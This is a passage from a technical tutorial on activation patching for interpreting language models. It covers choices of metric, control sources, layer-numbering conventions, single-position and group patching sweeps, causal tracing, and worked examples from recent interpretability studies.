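| Patch A | 3, 5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.48 | Rome |
| Patch B | 2, 2, 5 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.23 | London |

The divergence here is $D_{\text{KL}}(\text{source} \,\|\, \text{patched})$, scaled so that the target run scores 0. Patch A moves the model some way towards "Paris". Patch B adds nothing to "Paris" and makes the model answer "London", but its logit-difference score is twice that of A because it removes the lead of "Rome". Nanda warns about this for symmetric pairs, where setting all logits to zero already gives a recovery of 0.5.

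Heimersheim and Nanda nevertheless trust the logit difference most. Components add to the logits, so a component that always adds 1 to the difference has a measured effect of 1 in any context. Its effect on the probability depends on the starting point, and they note that two extra logits can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40. The logit difference also ignores components that raise both answers' logits equally. For cases like Patch B, researchers can also report the log-probability of each answer, as the temporal preference study does in its classification task.

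Probability can also miss negative heads, which work against the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda looked for these heads, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in their corrupted runs, so patching could lower that average by at most 0.03. Patching one known negative head lowered it by 0.022, which was too little to stand out from the other heads, but they detected the head using the logit difference.

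Counting changed answers hides partial effects and attributes the whole change to whichever component pushes the model over the threshold. It is better suited to testing a finished claim. Khan and colleagues report both the share of questions on which the model follows the name and the underlying scores. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) accepts that a patch has transferred a computation only if the order of the answers changes.

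The scaling can also cause problems when source and target outputs are nearly equal, because the denominator of the recovery is then close to zero and small fluctuations produce huge scores. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), which measures a probe's confidence instead of logits, discards the 20.1% of cases where source and target differ by less than 0.05.

*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) found a less obvious problem when comparing many pairs. Its first measure subtracted the target's output from both the source's and the patched run's. Because both differences then contained the same term, they could correlate even if the patch did nothing, and the measure duly failed a check with shuffled sources. The study replaced it with a regression that estimates separately how far the patched output follows the source and how far it follows the target:

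$$z_{\text{patched}} = \alpha + \beta\, z_{\text{source}} + \gamma\, z_{\text{target}} + \varepsilon$$

### Controls

The simplest control patches a run with its own states. Khan and colleagues did this and got a difference of exactly 0.0, which shows that inserting states does not by itself disturb the model. To show that the content of a state matters, the experimenter also needs to patch in states from other runs.

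Patching in states from an unrelated prompt is a control. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) repeats its patches with states from a different test item, 50 times per model. If these states restore the answer as well as the matching ones do, the patch is supplying something that all items share.

Random changes of matched size test whether any disturbance that large would have the same effect. *Encoded Early, Used Late* replaces the difference between source and target with a random vector of the same length. This control also helps interpret failed patches. If random changes in an early layer reach the output and the real difference doesn't, fading with depth alone doesn't explain the failure. *Represented but Ignored* uses a weaker control, a patch at the answer position in layer 1. That patch had almost no effect, but the two states there have had little chance to differ so early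 in the model.

Patching the same states in a different order tests whether their positions matter. If the effect remains, it comes from something the states have in common.

The most demanding control changes the wording but keeps the property under study. Gao and Gao, whose prompts list sentences with invented labels, replaced one sentence with another of the same class and length. The score moved by only +0.08 nats, against −2.87 for a sentence of the other class, and no patch from the same-class prompt moved it by more than 0.06. So their patches measure the effect of the class, not of the particular sentence. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) also uses a control source that follows the same rule with different tokens, but it looks for an effect that remains. Any such effect must come from content that does not depend on the tokens.

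Quirke's results show why patching needs a control source that calls for the same operation as the target. He patched the output of an attention head from a prompt about adding times into one about subtracting them, and the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when the source also called for subtraction, so the head was carrying something about the context. Without the second source, a researcher would have wrongly concluded that the head carried addition.

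### Which layer is layer 10?

Papers number layers differently, so two that report a change "at layer 16" may mean states one layer apart. Khan and colleagues patch the output of a layer, while Nanda patches its input, which excludes everything that layer adds. These points are named resid_post and resid_pre in common software, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. In most software, layer numbers start at zero, so the state $h^{(10)}$, after ten layers, is the output of layer 9 and the input of layer 10.

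Some models add information to a layer by routes other than its input. Qwen3-VL, which processes video, adds image features inside each of its first three layers. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, patching the input of the first layer therefore can't keep out the shuffled frames, because their features are added again in the next two layers.

### A design for one pair

Suppose we want to find which hidden states of GPT-2 XL carry a landmark's city, and the target prompt is "The Colosseum is in". If the tokenizer splits "Colosseum" into four tokens and "Louvre" into two, "The Louvre is in" is a poor source prompt because its positions don't line up with the target's. If "Eiffel Tower" also takes four tokens, "The Eiffel Tower is in" is a suitable source, since both prompts then have seven tokens, with the name at positions 2 to 5.

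The model must answer "Paris" and "Rome" on the unpatched prompts, with a clear gap in logit difference. Position 1 is the same in both runs and needs no patch. The other six positions in 48 layers require 288 runs, and another 288 with source and target exchanged. For every run, the experimenter records the logit difference, the log-probability of each city and the top answer. The controls for the Colosseum run are:

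| Source of the states | Expected result |
| --- | --- |
| the Colosseum run itself | no change |
| the Eiffel Tower run, all positions of a layer | recovery of 1 in every layer |
| another landmark in Rome, with four tokens | "Rome" stays on top |
| a landmark in London, with four tokens | "London" rises, "Paris" does not |
| a random change of the same size | little change |

Patching from the London source measures how much recovery comes from losing "Rome" alone. If that recovery is 0.5 at some position and layer, a recovery of 0.5 from the Eiffel Tower source there is no evidence that the state carries "Paris". A sensible rule, fixed before the first run, is to count a state only if the Eiffel Tower source produces more recovery than the London one and also raises the log-probability of "Paris". Even when a state passes this rule, high recovery at the name tokens in the first few layers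 is weak evidence, because a patch there nearly replaces the words of the prompt. Testing one pair with the Rome, London and random sources at every position and layer, in both directions, takes about 2,300 short runs.

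## Patching one position at a time and reading the map

A sweep patches every cell of the grid, one at a time, and plots the recoveries on a map with a column for each position and a row for each layer. For two prompts of $n$ tokens each and a model with $L$ layers, the experimenter runs both prompts once without a patch and stores all $L \times n$ hidden states from the source run. The experimenter then reruns the target prompt once for each stored state, patching in only that state.

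Experimenters usually sweep many pairs and average the maps cell by cell. Each pair takes $Ln + 2$ runs for $L$ layers and $n$ positions. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) swept the 12 layers of GPT-2 small at 15 positions, which takes 180 patched runs for one pair. A sweep in both directions over the 34 tokens, 36 layers and 160 pairs of *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* takes about 390,000 runs.

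A patch doesn't change states in earlier layers or at earlier positions, so a program can reuse those states from the target run and recompute only about a quarter of the grid on average. But reusing stored states risks mixing the effects of different patches. This happened in the first version of *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026), where patches reused a cached state that earlier patches had modified. The corrected version runs every patch in a fresh pass.

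Attribution patching, a method from Nanda that needs less compute, estimates the whole map from two forward passes and one backward pass. It multiplies the difference between the source and target states by the gradient of the output. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, measured the error of such an estimate at the final position of Qwen3-32B, after layer 54 of 64. Real patches changed the right answer's lead over its strongest competitor by 0.90 logits on average, and the gradient estimate was off by 0.18. That is accurate enough to find promising cells, which the experimenter can then test with real patches.

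### Why the effect moves to the final position

Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, use the source prompt "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the" and a target prompt with "actor" in place of "linguist". They patched each of the 14 positions in every layer of OLMo-2-13B. The patch worked at the noun that differs in early layers and at the final position in late layers.

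Attention produces this pattern. In the early layers, it has moved little information about the actor to the final position. Patching the noun at this stage changes the answer because the later layers use "linguist" from its column. Patching the final position hardly changes the state there, and the later layers still use "actor" from the noun. Once attention has copied the noun to the final position, patching that position changes the answer and patching the noun no longer does, even though the noun's column may still hold the word. *MicroLens* (2026), which describes a tool for viewing the grid, calls this move from the noun to the final position a "handoff".

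The crossover layer is the layer around which the patch stops working at the earlier position and starts working at the final one. If $R_{\text{early}}(\ell)$ and $R_{\text{final}}(\ell)$ are the recoveries at the two positions after layer $\ell$, we can define it as the first layer where $R_{\text{final}}(\ell) > R_{\text{early}}(\ell)$. In the toy model that adds numbers, this is layer 1, where recovery is 0.67 at the final position and 0.33 at the earlier one.

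A vertical streak of bright (high-recovery) cells is usually a single finding, because the residual stream carries the same content from layer to layer. The ends of the streak are more informative. A patch after layer 15 at any position before the last can affect the next-word prediction only through attention in layer 16 and above. If patching works after layer 15 but not after layer 16, attention in layer 16 probably moved the crucial information to a later position.

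The change can be abrupt or gradual. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how a model compares numbers, found that average recovery at the final position rose from 0.09 to 0.55 in one layer, layer 20. In the temporal preference study, patching the final position had no measurable effect in layers 0 to 19, and recovery then rose from below 10% to about 80% over layers 20 to 27. An average over many pairs can rise gradually even if every pair switches abruptly. For example, if ten pairs switch at ten different layers from 20 to 29, their average rises in a straight line. Maps of individual pairs would show whether each one switches abruptly or gradually.

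Some cells in the map have negative recovery. *From Correlation to Cause* used the task in which John gives something to Mary. Patching the position of the right answer, "Mary", had a positive effect throughout the network, and patching the final position began to have an effect in layers 10 and 11. Patching the position of "John" had a strongly negative effect in early layers, which faded by the middle layers. The paper attributes the negative effect to attention heads that suppress the repeated name.

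Recovery can also be negative when the patch creates a sentence that neither run contained. Suppose the source is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" and the target swaps the names throughout, so its answer is "John". Copying the first "John" over the target's first "Mary" at the embeddings produces "When John and John went to the store, Mary gave the bag to". This probably makes "John" even more likely, although the patch came from the run whose answer is "Mary".

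### Causal tracing

The best-known maps of this kind are the causal traces that Meng and colleagues made for GPT-2 XL, with noise in the subject's name instead of a second prompt. They measured probabilities instead of logits. Let $P$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*$ its probability in the noised run, and $P_{*,h}$ its probability in the noised run with hidden state $h$ restored. Then

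$$\text{total effect} = P - P_*, \qquad \text{indirect effect of } h = P_{*,h} - P_*$$

Over about 1,000 factual statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at the last token of the subject after layer 15, recovered 8.7 points, or 47% of the loss. The last token matters most, probably because it is the first position where the model can read the subject's whole name.

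Restoring the state at the final position had a strong effect only in late layers. After the last layer, restoring it must recover all 18.6 points.

They also restored the outputs of feed-forward and attention steps separately, ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, the feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6. Attention mattered more at the final position. They concluded that feed-forward steps at the subject retrieve the fact and attention later moves it to the end of the prompt. The maps for GPT-J and GPT-NeoX looked similar.

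In a further test, they restored a hidden state at the last subject token while holding the feed-forward outputs there at their noised values. States in the lowest layers then lost most of their effect, while those in higher layers kept it. So a cell for a low layer can be bright because of processing that happens in later layers.

The crossover layer also depends on the prompt. In causal traces of about 40 prompts in GPT-2 XL, it was around layers 7 to 13 for strings such as ".co.uk", 15 to 22 for stock English phrases, and 25 to 35 for facts. The model also predicts the familiar strings more confidently, so the kind of content may not be the only reason the layers differ.

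### Adding days to a weekday

A prompt with two inputs can show which of them a cell holds. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?". Suppose this is the source and the target is "What day is four days after Friday?". The answer after a patch then depends on what the patched state contributes:

| What the patch transfers | Answer of the patched run |
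| --- | --- |
| nothing the model uses | Tuesday |
| the number "two" | Sunday |
| the day "Monday" | Friday |
| the finished answer | Wednesday |

They patched 4,096 pairs. Patching the final position after layer 15 produced an answer that combined the source's number with the target's day in 81% of cases. From about layer 18, patching that position transferred the finished answer. Patching the weekday's position stopped having an effect after layer 17, which suggests that attention in layer 18 copies the day to the final position. Llama therefore seems to move the number to the final position first, then the day, and add them there.

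Some pairs can't show whether patching transferred the number or the day. In the paper's example, "two days after Monday" is patched into "five days after Thursday", and transferring either the number or the day gives Saturday. If days and numbers were evenly mixed, this would happen in about one pair in seven, too rarely to explain the 81%.

No layer allowed them to transfer only the day at the final position, because the number was already there when the day arrived. Replacing the whole state would replace both. They therefore trained a matrix $\mathbf{R}$ to pick out a few directions in the hidden state, and replaced only the target's content in those directions:

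$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{target}} + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{R}^{\top}(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}})$$

Using eight directions between the attention and feed-forward steps of layer 18, this method transferred the day in 98.7% of test pairs. With a separately trained matrix, it transferred the number in 98.5%. With a third matrix, applied after the feed-forward step, it transferred the answer in 98.3%. The day was present at the final position, although the ordinary map had no cell showing it.

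### Option names in Laya

Khan and colleagues found a similar move in Laya, the model whose option names they had moved to the wrong descriptions. Instead of predicting a word at a final position, Laya scores each option at a marker token placed before the option's name. Each patch covered all tokens of one role, so theirs is a map of groups and not of single positions. Recovery here measures how far the original states restored the lead of the correctly described option:

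| Patched tokens | Layer 8 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Names | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Markers | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Names, held-out question types | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Markers, held-out question types | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

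The crossover is at layer 16 for both sets of questions. Patching the description, question or text tokens restored almost nothing in any layer.

The two groups' recoveries don't have to add up to 1. At layer 16 in the first set, they add up to 1.46, so each group can supply part of the same correction.

A separate experiment supports this reading of the map. Khan and colleagues blocked attention from each marker to its own name, one layer at a time. Without blocking, Laya followed the misplaced name on 66.9% of the questions. Blocking layer 16 lowered that rate by 41.2 points, more than any other single layer. Blocking layers 14 to 17 together lowered it to 16.2%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. They had predicted beforehand that Laya would read the names in the first third of the network.

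### What a failed patch means

Rana's experiment contains a clear null result. He gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with a one-word answer, with and without an instruction not to use that word. He then patched the final position, copying states from the run without the instruction into the run with it. The test used 250 prompts, half of which the model got wrong by giving the forbidden word. Positive numbers mean that the patch made the forbidden word more likely:

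| Patched layer | 0–17 | 18–19 | 20–23 | 24–25 | 26–27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model had obeyed | less than 0.01 either way | +0.01 to +0.03 | +0.01 to +0.06 | +0.02 to +0.07 | +0.24 to +0.38 |
| Model had disobeyed | less than 0.01 either way | −0.01 to 0.00 | −0.05 to −0.14 | −0.14 to −0.15 | −0.11 to −0.14 |

A patch at the final position leaves in place the words of the instruction and everything the model has computed at their positions. As Rana notes, later layers can still read the instruction there. The null result in the first 18 layers therefore shows only that replacing the state at the final position is not enough to undo the instruction, not that those layers ignore it. To find where the instruction's effect is held before layer 18, he would have had to patch other positions too.

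Layer 27 is the last layer, so the patched run must give exactly the probabilities of the run without the instruction. The +0.38 there is therefore only the average amount by which the instruction lowered the word's probability in the prompts where the model obeyed. The +0.24 at layer 26 is informative because one layer of the target's computation still follows the patch. Patching at layer 26 recovered about 63% of the instruction's effect, while patching at layer 25 recovered much less.

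The negative values mean that, in the prompts where the model disobeyed, removing the instruction's influence made the forbidden word less likely. In this sample, naming the word had on average made it more likely, an effect Rana describes as priming.

An early patch can fail even if the patched state contains the relevant information. In Laya, a probe can identify an option's name from the marker's state as early as layer 0, yet patching the markers before layer 13 recovered less than 0.05. Layers 13 to 16 read the misplaced names into the markers again, so any correction from the patch was lost.

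### Splitting the effect between state and context

Hu and colleagues give an exact formula for what a single-position patch leaves out. Let $v$ be the hidden state at the final position after some layer, and $K$ the hidden states at all other positions. Let $f(v; K)$ be the output that the remaining layers compute from them, for example the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". With $S$ for source and $T$ for target,

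$$f(v_S; K_S) - f(v_T; K_T) = \underbrace{f(v_S; K_T) - f(v_T; K_T)}_{\text{state effect}} + \underbrace{f(v_S; K_S) - f(v_S; K_T)}_{\text{remaining-context effect}}$$

The equation always holds because the output of the patched run, $f(v_S; K_T)$, appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The state effect is the change that the patch causes, and dividing it by the left-hand side gives the recovery $R$. The remaining context accounts for the rest, $1 - R$.

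Suppose the four possible combinations give these logit differences:

| | Other positions from the target | Other positions from the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final state from the target | −3 | 2 |
| Final state from the source | 0.5 | 4 |

The gap between the two unpatched runs is 4 − (−3) = 7. The patch raises the target's output from −3 to 0.5, so the state effect is 3.5 and the recovery is 3.5/7 = 0.5. Replacing the other positions as well raises the output from 0.5 to 4, so the remaining-context effect is also 3.5. In an early layer, the patched run might reach only −2.8, which would make the state effect 0.2 and the remaining-context effect 6.8. A state effect near zero at the final position therefore means that nearly all of the gap depends on the other positions.

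The split depends on the direction of the patch. If we put the target's state into the source run, the output falls from 4 to 2, so the state effect is only 2 of the 7, or 29%. In this example, the source's other positions can make up for part of what its final state provided, so both percentages depend on the rest of the run as well as the hidden state.

To measure the size of these effects, Hu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B answer multiple-choice reading questions and reworded versions of them, 601 pairs in total. Rewording the whole prompt changed the right answer's lead by 1.15 logits on average. Patching only the reworded prompt's state at the final position into the original run, after layer 54, changed it by 0.90. Within a pair, the two changes differed by 0.39 on average, so the other positions still made a considerable difference with ten layers left. All three figures are averages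 of absolute values, so the last two don't sum to the first.

They also swapped the final state after layer 52 and let the model compute the next two layers. At layer 54, the resulting change in the final state differed from the change caused by the full rewording by 48% of the latter's size. This gap came from reading the other positions during those two layers.

A second set of questions included 187 rewordings that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. Replacing only the last token's state after layer 54 with the one from the original question repaired 80.7% of them. In Gemma 4 31B, the same kind of patch after layer 38 of 60 repaired only 4 of 24 failures, but the layers and questions differ too much to compare the models.

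### What a bright cell permits

If a cell has high recovery, the two runs' states at that position and layer differ in a way that later layers use. Replacing the target's state there with the source's, while leaving the rest of the target run unpatched, is also enough to produce that share of the change in output. Both conclusions apply to the prompts tested and the difference between them.

The direction of the change in that cell mattered. Hu and colleagues moved the final state halfway towards the original question's state in 72 of the failed rewordings, which repaired 51.4% of them. Random changes of the same size repaired 2.8%.

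Late cells might also be bright only because the source and target states differ more in late layers, which makes the patch larger. To test this, Hu and colleagues applied changes of equal size in six layers, each towards the original question's state in that layer. The right answer's lead grew by 0.02 logits in layer 40, 0.47 in layer 54 and 0.42 in layer 56, so patch size alone doesn't explain the difference between early and late layers.

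High recovery in a cell doesn't show that the model computed the content there. In the weekday task, recovery is high at the position of "Monday" through layer 17, but Llama adds the number and the day at the final position. High recovery also doesn't show that the content is only in that cell, since patching either of two positions alone can give high recovery.

A bright cell also doesn't show what information the position holds, unless the experiment gives each possibility a different answer. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) did this for a model that answers questions about images. Patching the token that names a shape transferred the source's question up to layer 15, so the model answered that question about the target's own image. Around layer 20, patching the same token transferred a pointer, an intermediate result between question and answer, in 36% of cases. Patching the colon just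 before the answer transferred the pointer in layers 23 to 29, most often in layer 24, at 79%. From layer 30, it transferred the source's answer. A map of only whether the answer changed would have shown two bright streaks without these differences. Patching a single position between the two tokens never changed the answer in any layer, although the information must have passed from one token to the other.

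Finally, the layer with the strongest effect on the map is not necessarily the best one to edit. In GPT-J, the strength of a layer's causal tracing effect is nearly uncorrelated with how well editing that layer's feed-forward weights inserts a new fact.

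## Patching groups of positions when one is not enough

A map of single-position patches can show low recovery in every cell of a row, even though the row as a whole determines the answer. It can also show high recovery in two cells when the model needs only one of them. Both patterns arise when the effect of patching one position depends on the activation at another.

### Redundant copies and jointly needed pieces

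Suppose the source and target runs differ at only two positions of some layer, A and B. Each position can hold the source's state or the target's, so there are four possible rows. The table shows the answer in two simple cases:

| State at A | State at B | Answer if one source state is enough | Answer if both are needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| target | target | target's | target's |
| source | target | source's | target's |
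| target | source | source's | target's |
| source | source | source's | source's |

If either of two positions' states is enough on its own to produce the answer, removing the states one at a time will miss both positions. Inserting them one at a time will miss both if the answer needs the two states together.

The table also shows that inserting the source's state at A gives the same row as removing it at B. More generally, inserting the source's states at any group of positions gives the same row, and so the same prediction, as starting from the source run and putting the target's states everywhere else. A single-position sweep in both directions therefore tests groups of one position and groups of all but one. In the Eiffel Tower and Colosseum prompts, six positions differ, so each layer has 2⁶ = 64 possible rows. The two unpatched runs and the twelve single-position patches cover 14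 of them.

Suppose two positions each hold either an Eiffel Tower state or a Colosseum state, and the model answers "Paris" or "Rome". If one Eiffel Tower state is enough for "Paris", the model can answer "Rome" only when both positions hold Colosseum states. The positions are then redundant for "Paris" but jointly needed for "Rome". One Colosseum state can't also be enough for "Rome", because a prompt with one state of each kind would then require both answers.

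When recovery is partial, the difference between the joint patch and the two single ones measures the interaction:

$$I = R_{AB} - R_A - R_B$$

$I$ is positive if the positions mainly work together and negative if they mainly duplicate each other. In the earlier toy models, it is 0 for the model that adds, about 0.4 for the one that multiplies, and −1 for the one that takes the larger number. Layers can duplicate each other too, as *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* reports for factual recall.

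### Components that compensate for a change

A patch can also look weak because later components counteract it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers knocked out one attention layer during factual recall, another attention layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found similar compensation on ordinary text in many later layers of several models. This compensation was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied between attention heads.

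Removing a component completely can't show how the compensation works. Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference, but removing it lowers the total by only 0.9, which corresponds to the 70% compensation that Heimersheim and Nanda cite. Two mechanisms would explain this:

| Head's signal | Backup that switches on when the signal is gone | Counterweight that always cancels 70% |
| --- | --- | --- |
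| full | 3 + 0 = 3 | 3 − 2.1 = 0.9 |
| half | 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 − 1.05 = 0.45 |
| none | 0 + 2.1 = 2.1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The loss is 0.9 in both cases. They differ only in the middle row, where removing half the signal causes a loss of 1.5 with a backup and 0.45 with a counterweight.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues set these neurons to values between their values for a true statement and for its false counterpart, then measured how much each of 81 later components contributed. The contributions of 68 components changed reliably with the neurons' values, with 52 opposing the neurons and 16 reinforcing them. Straight lines fitted to three values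 also predicted the contributions at values in between.

The opposition already existed in the undamaged model, so these components are counterweights, not backups. In GPT-2 small's task with John and Mary, seven of the ten heads that the method could reach were also counterweights. The 81 components are not a random sample, because Ahmad and colleagues chose those that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. Their result still affects how to interpret a low recovery. If a counterweight cancels most of what a patched state supplies, the low recovery correctly measures the state's net effect but understates its direct contribution. To measure the direct contribution, the experimenter can hold the counterweight at its target-run value during the patch.

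### Growing and shrinking a group

With six differing positions, an experimenter can test all 64 rows. With 30 there are more than a billion, so finding a sufficient group requires a search:

1. Choose a layer and a threshold, for example a recovery of 0.9 with the source's answer on top.
2. Start from the target run. Try each position outside the group, and add the one that raises recovery most, or any one if none raises it. Repeat until recovery reaches the threshold.
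3. Put the target's state back at one position of the group at a time. If recovery stays above the threshold, leave that position out. Continue until every remaining position is needed.
4. Put the target's states at the group that remains and the source's states everywhere else. If the source's answer still appears, another group can also produce it, so search the other positions.
5. Test the groups on new prompt pairs, against random groups of the same size.

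The second step always ends, because patching the whole row gives a recovery of 1. For 30 positions, it takes at most 465 runs. Patching spans of several tokens instead of single positions shortens the search.

Suppose the model gives the source's answer when either position C or both A and B are patched, and D is irrelevant. The search adds C first and stops, so only the fourth step reveals A and B. If the experimenter instead starts from the full row and only removes positions, the result depends on the order of removal. Trying to remove A first, then B, C and D, leaves only C, while trying C first leaves A and B.

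Automated searches have the same weaknesses. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) uses a toy transformer built so that either of two heads is enough. The paper's pruning algorithm dropped the first head it tried and kept the other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite failure in searches that insert clean states one at a time and discard any that have no effect. If two components work only together, such a search discards the first and finds at most the second. The second step above therefore adds a position even if none raises recovery.

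After the third step, no single position can be dropped from the group, but a different group with fewer positions may also be sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda note that researchers usually don't claim to have found the smallest set of components, only a sufficient one.

A coarser design avoids the search by fixing two groups of positions in advance. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models cope with misspelt or replaced words. At every fifth layer, it copies states from the intact text either into all positions where the tokens differ or into all the others. At the embeddings, only patching the first group can have an effect. If patching the second group has an effect at a later layer, the error has changed the states of words that were correct. The study reports the average absolute change in logits per position, which measures the size of an effect but not whether it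 favours the right answer.

### A task spread over the examples in a prompt

Models can pick up a task from examples. After five pairs such as "cat" and "CAT", a model that reads "dog" will usually answer "DOG". Cheng and Zhang (2026), in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, studied where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct holds the task in such a prompt. Their eight tasks included writing a word in capitals, repeating it, counting its letters, doubling a number and naming an antonym.

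In one experiment, researchers ran ten prompts for the source task, averaged the hidden states at each position across the prompts, and inserted the averages into prompts for the target task. They counted a patch as a transfer if the model then gave the right answer for the source task.

Patching one position had a 0% task transfer rate at the last token of the examples and the first token of the new input, both tested at all 28 layers, and at a separator, tested at layer 14. But a probe at the last token of the examples identified the task with 100% accuracy from layer 4 onwards.

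Patching many positions worked for some tasks. With capitals as the source and repetition as the target, the rates at layer 8 were:

| Patched positions | Transfer |
| --- | --- |
| all tokens of the examples | 96% |
| outputs of the examples | 94% |
| inputs of the examples | 0% |
| last example only | 0% |

The 96% comes from 50 prompts and has a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 99%. The same patch had a rate of 15% at layer 4, 30% at layer 12 and 10% at layer 16. In three other small models, the best rates for this pair of tasks were 90%, 60% and 40%, also from patching about 30% of the way through the layers.

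This pair is far from typical. Cheng and Zhang report an average of 16.7% over all 56 combinations of source and target task, but the individual rates they list average only 12.3%. Seven combinations reached 50% or more, and 43 had a rate of 0%.

The scoring may explain some of these numbers. When doubling was the source task, every rate was 0%, but the other tasks' inputs are words or letters, which can't be doubled. When capitals were the source and doubling the target, the rate was 100%, but a number doesn't change when written in capitals, so a model that merely copied the number would also have counted as a success.

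Cheng and Zhang also replaced random subsets of the output tokens for three combinations that transferred well. Replacing one or three positions gave 0%, five or seven gave 1%, ten gave 10%, and all of them (about 19) gave 90%. They conclude that every output position contributes necessary information. But they didn't test any number between 10 and 19, so 15 positions might be enough. A random subset also mixes tokens from two tasks within the same example, which may be worse than replacing whole examples.

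In another test, adding noise to the last token of the examples never disrupted the task. This fits the truth table. If the model keeps performing the target's task as long as enough of the target's examples remain, then no single example is necessary, and the model switches to the source's task only if most of the positions are patched.

In a control experiment, inserting the right states at shuffled positions still made capitals replace repetition in 55% of cases, compared with 95% when the order was correct. More than half of the effect therefore didn't depend on which output position received which state.

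Cheng and Zhang believe that the states hold a template for the output's format rather than an abstract task. Their main evidence is that transfer fell to 0% between two versions of the capitals task, one of which ended each output with a full stop. However, a full stop can add a token to every example, so the source and target positions may no longer have lined up. Transfer was 95% to 100% between two versions of a sentiment task, one with the labels "positive" and "negative" and the other with "good" and "bad". Those labels probably take one token each, so good alignment would also produce this result.

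Cheng and Zhang's finding that patching single positions fails is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because they didn't patch the final position. Each prompt ends with a marker for the output, and the model predicts the answer from the marker's last token. Their other results suggest that information about the task reaches this token. At layer 16, replacing all the examples transferred the task in only 10% of cases. Noise at the first token of the new input lowered accuracy by 53% to 100% up to layer 14, but by at most 7% from layer 16. Since every row determines the answer, later positions probably hold the task by then.

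All the zeros from patching single positions therefore don't rule out a compact task state at the final position, like the task vectors that other researchers transplant into new prompts. To test for one, an experimenter would patch the final position at every layer and score only the first token of the answer, because the model computes later tokens at new positions that the patch doesn't replace.

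### Windows that include or exclude the final position

Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) made this comparison directly in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, using sequences from hidden Markov models. Such a process moves at random between hidden states, here four, and each state emits symbols with fixed probabilities. To predict the next symbol, a language model has to estimate the current hidden state from the symbols so far. The latest symbol is enough if each state nearly always emits one symbol that no other state emits, but if the emissions are noisy, the language model must combine evidence from many symbols.

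In Qwen3-1.7B, they copied states from one sequence into another over windows of one, two, four or six neighbouring positions, in every layer. The windows ended either at the final position or just before it:

| Window | One position | Four to six positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ends at the final position | prediction transfers almost completely | slightly stronger still |
| ends just before it | almost no effect | often enough if emissions are noisy, mainly in later layers |

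The final position's activations thus contain most of the model's estimate of the hidden state. This result is guaranteed in the last layer. In the first three layers, patching the final position failed when emissions were noisy, even though a probe could already recover the correct estimate from that position.

The windows that stop before the final position show that the model can also take the estimate from several earlier positions. But the final position and the earlier ones can't each fully determine the prediction for the same pair of sequences in the same layer. If the final position alone decides the prediction, leaving it unpatched should preserve the target's prediction even when every earlier position holds the source's states. So windows that include the final position and windows that stop before it probably have their strong effects in different layers or for different sequences.

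Dai and colleagues also patched OLMo-2-1B, which predicts these sequences less well. A probe could read the estimate from OLMo's state at one position, but replacing that whole state didn't transfer the prediction. The window experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, so the information OLMo uses might still be spread over several positions.

### Prefix patching

A prefix patch replaces the states in one layer at every position from the start of the text up to some position $t$. A text of $n$ tokens has only $n$ prefixes, so the experimenter can test them all without knowing where the information is. If a word's content has moved a few positions to the right, a longer prefix will include it. In each layer, the length of the shortest prefix that restores the source's answer shows how far the information has travelled.

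Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, used prefix patching to tell algorithms apart. They trained models to read a list of reshufflings of three or five objects and give the objects' order after each one. The source and target lists differed only in the first reshuffling. Suppose there are eight reshufflings, $a_0$ to $a_7$. Three algorithms predict different lengths for the shortest effective prefix:

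| Patch after layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sequential: one more reshuffling per layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Associative: blocks double in each layer | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Parallel: everything at once in layer 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

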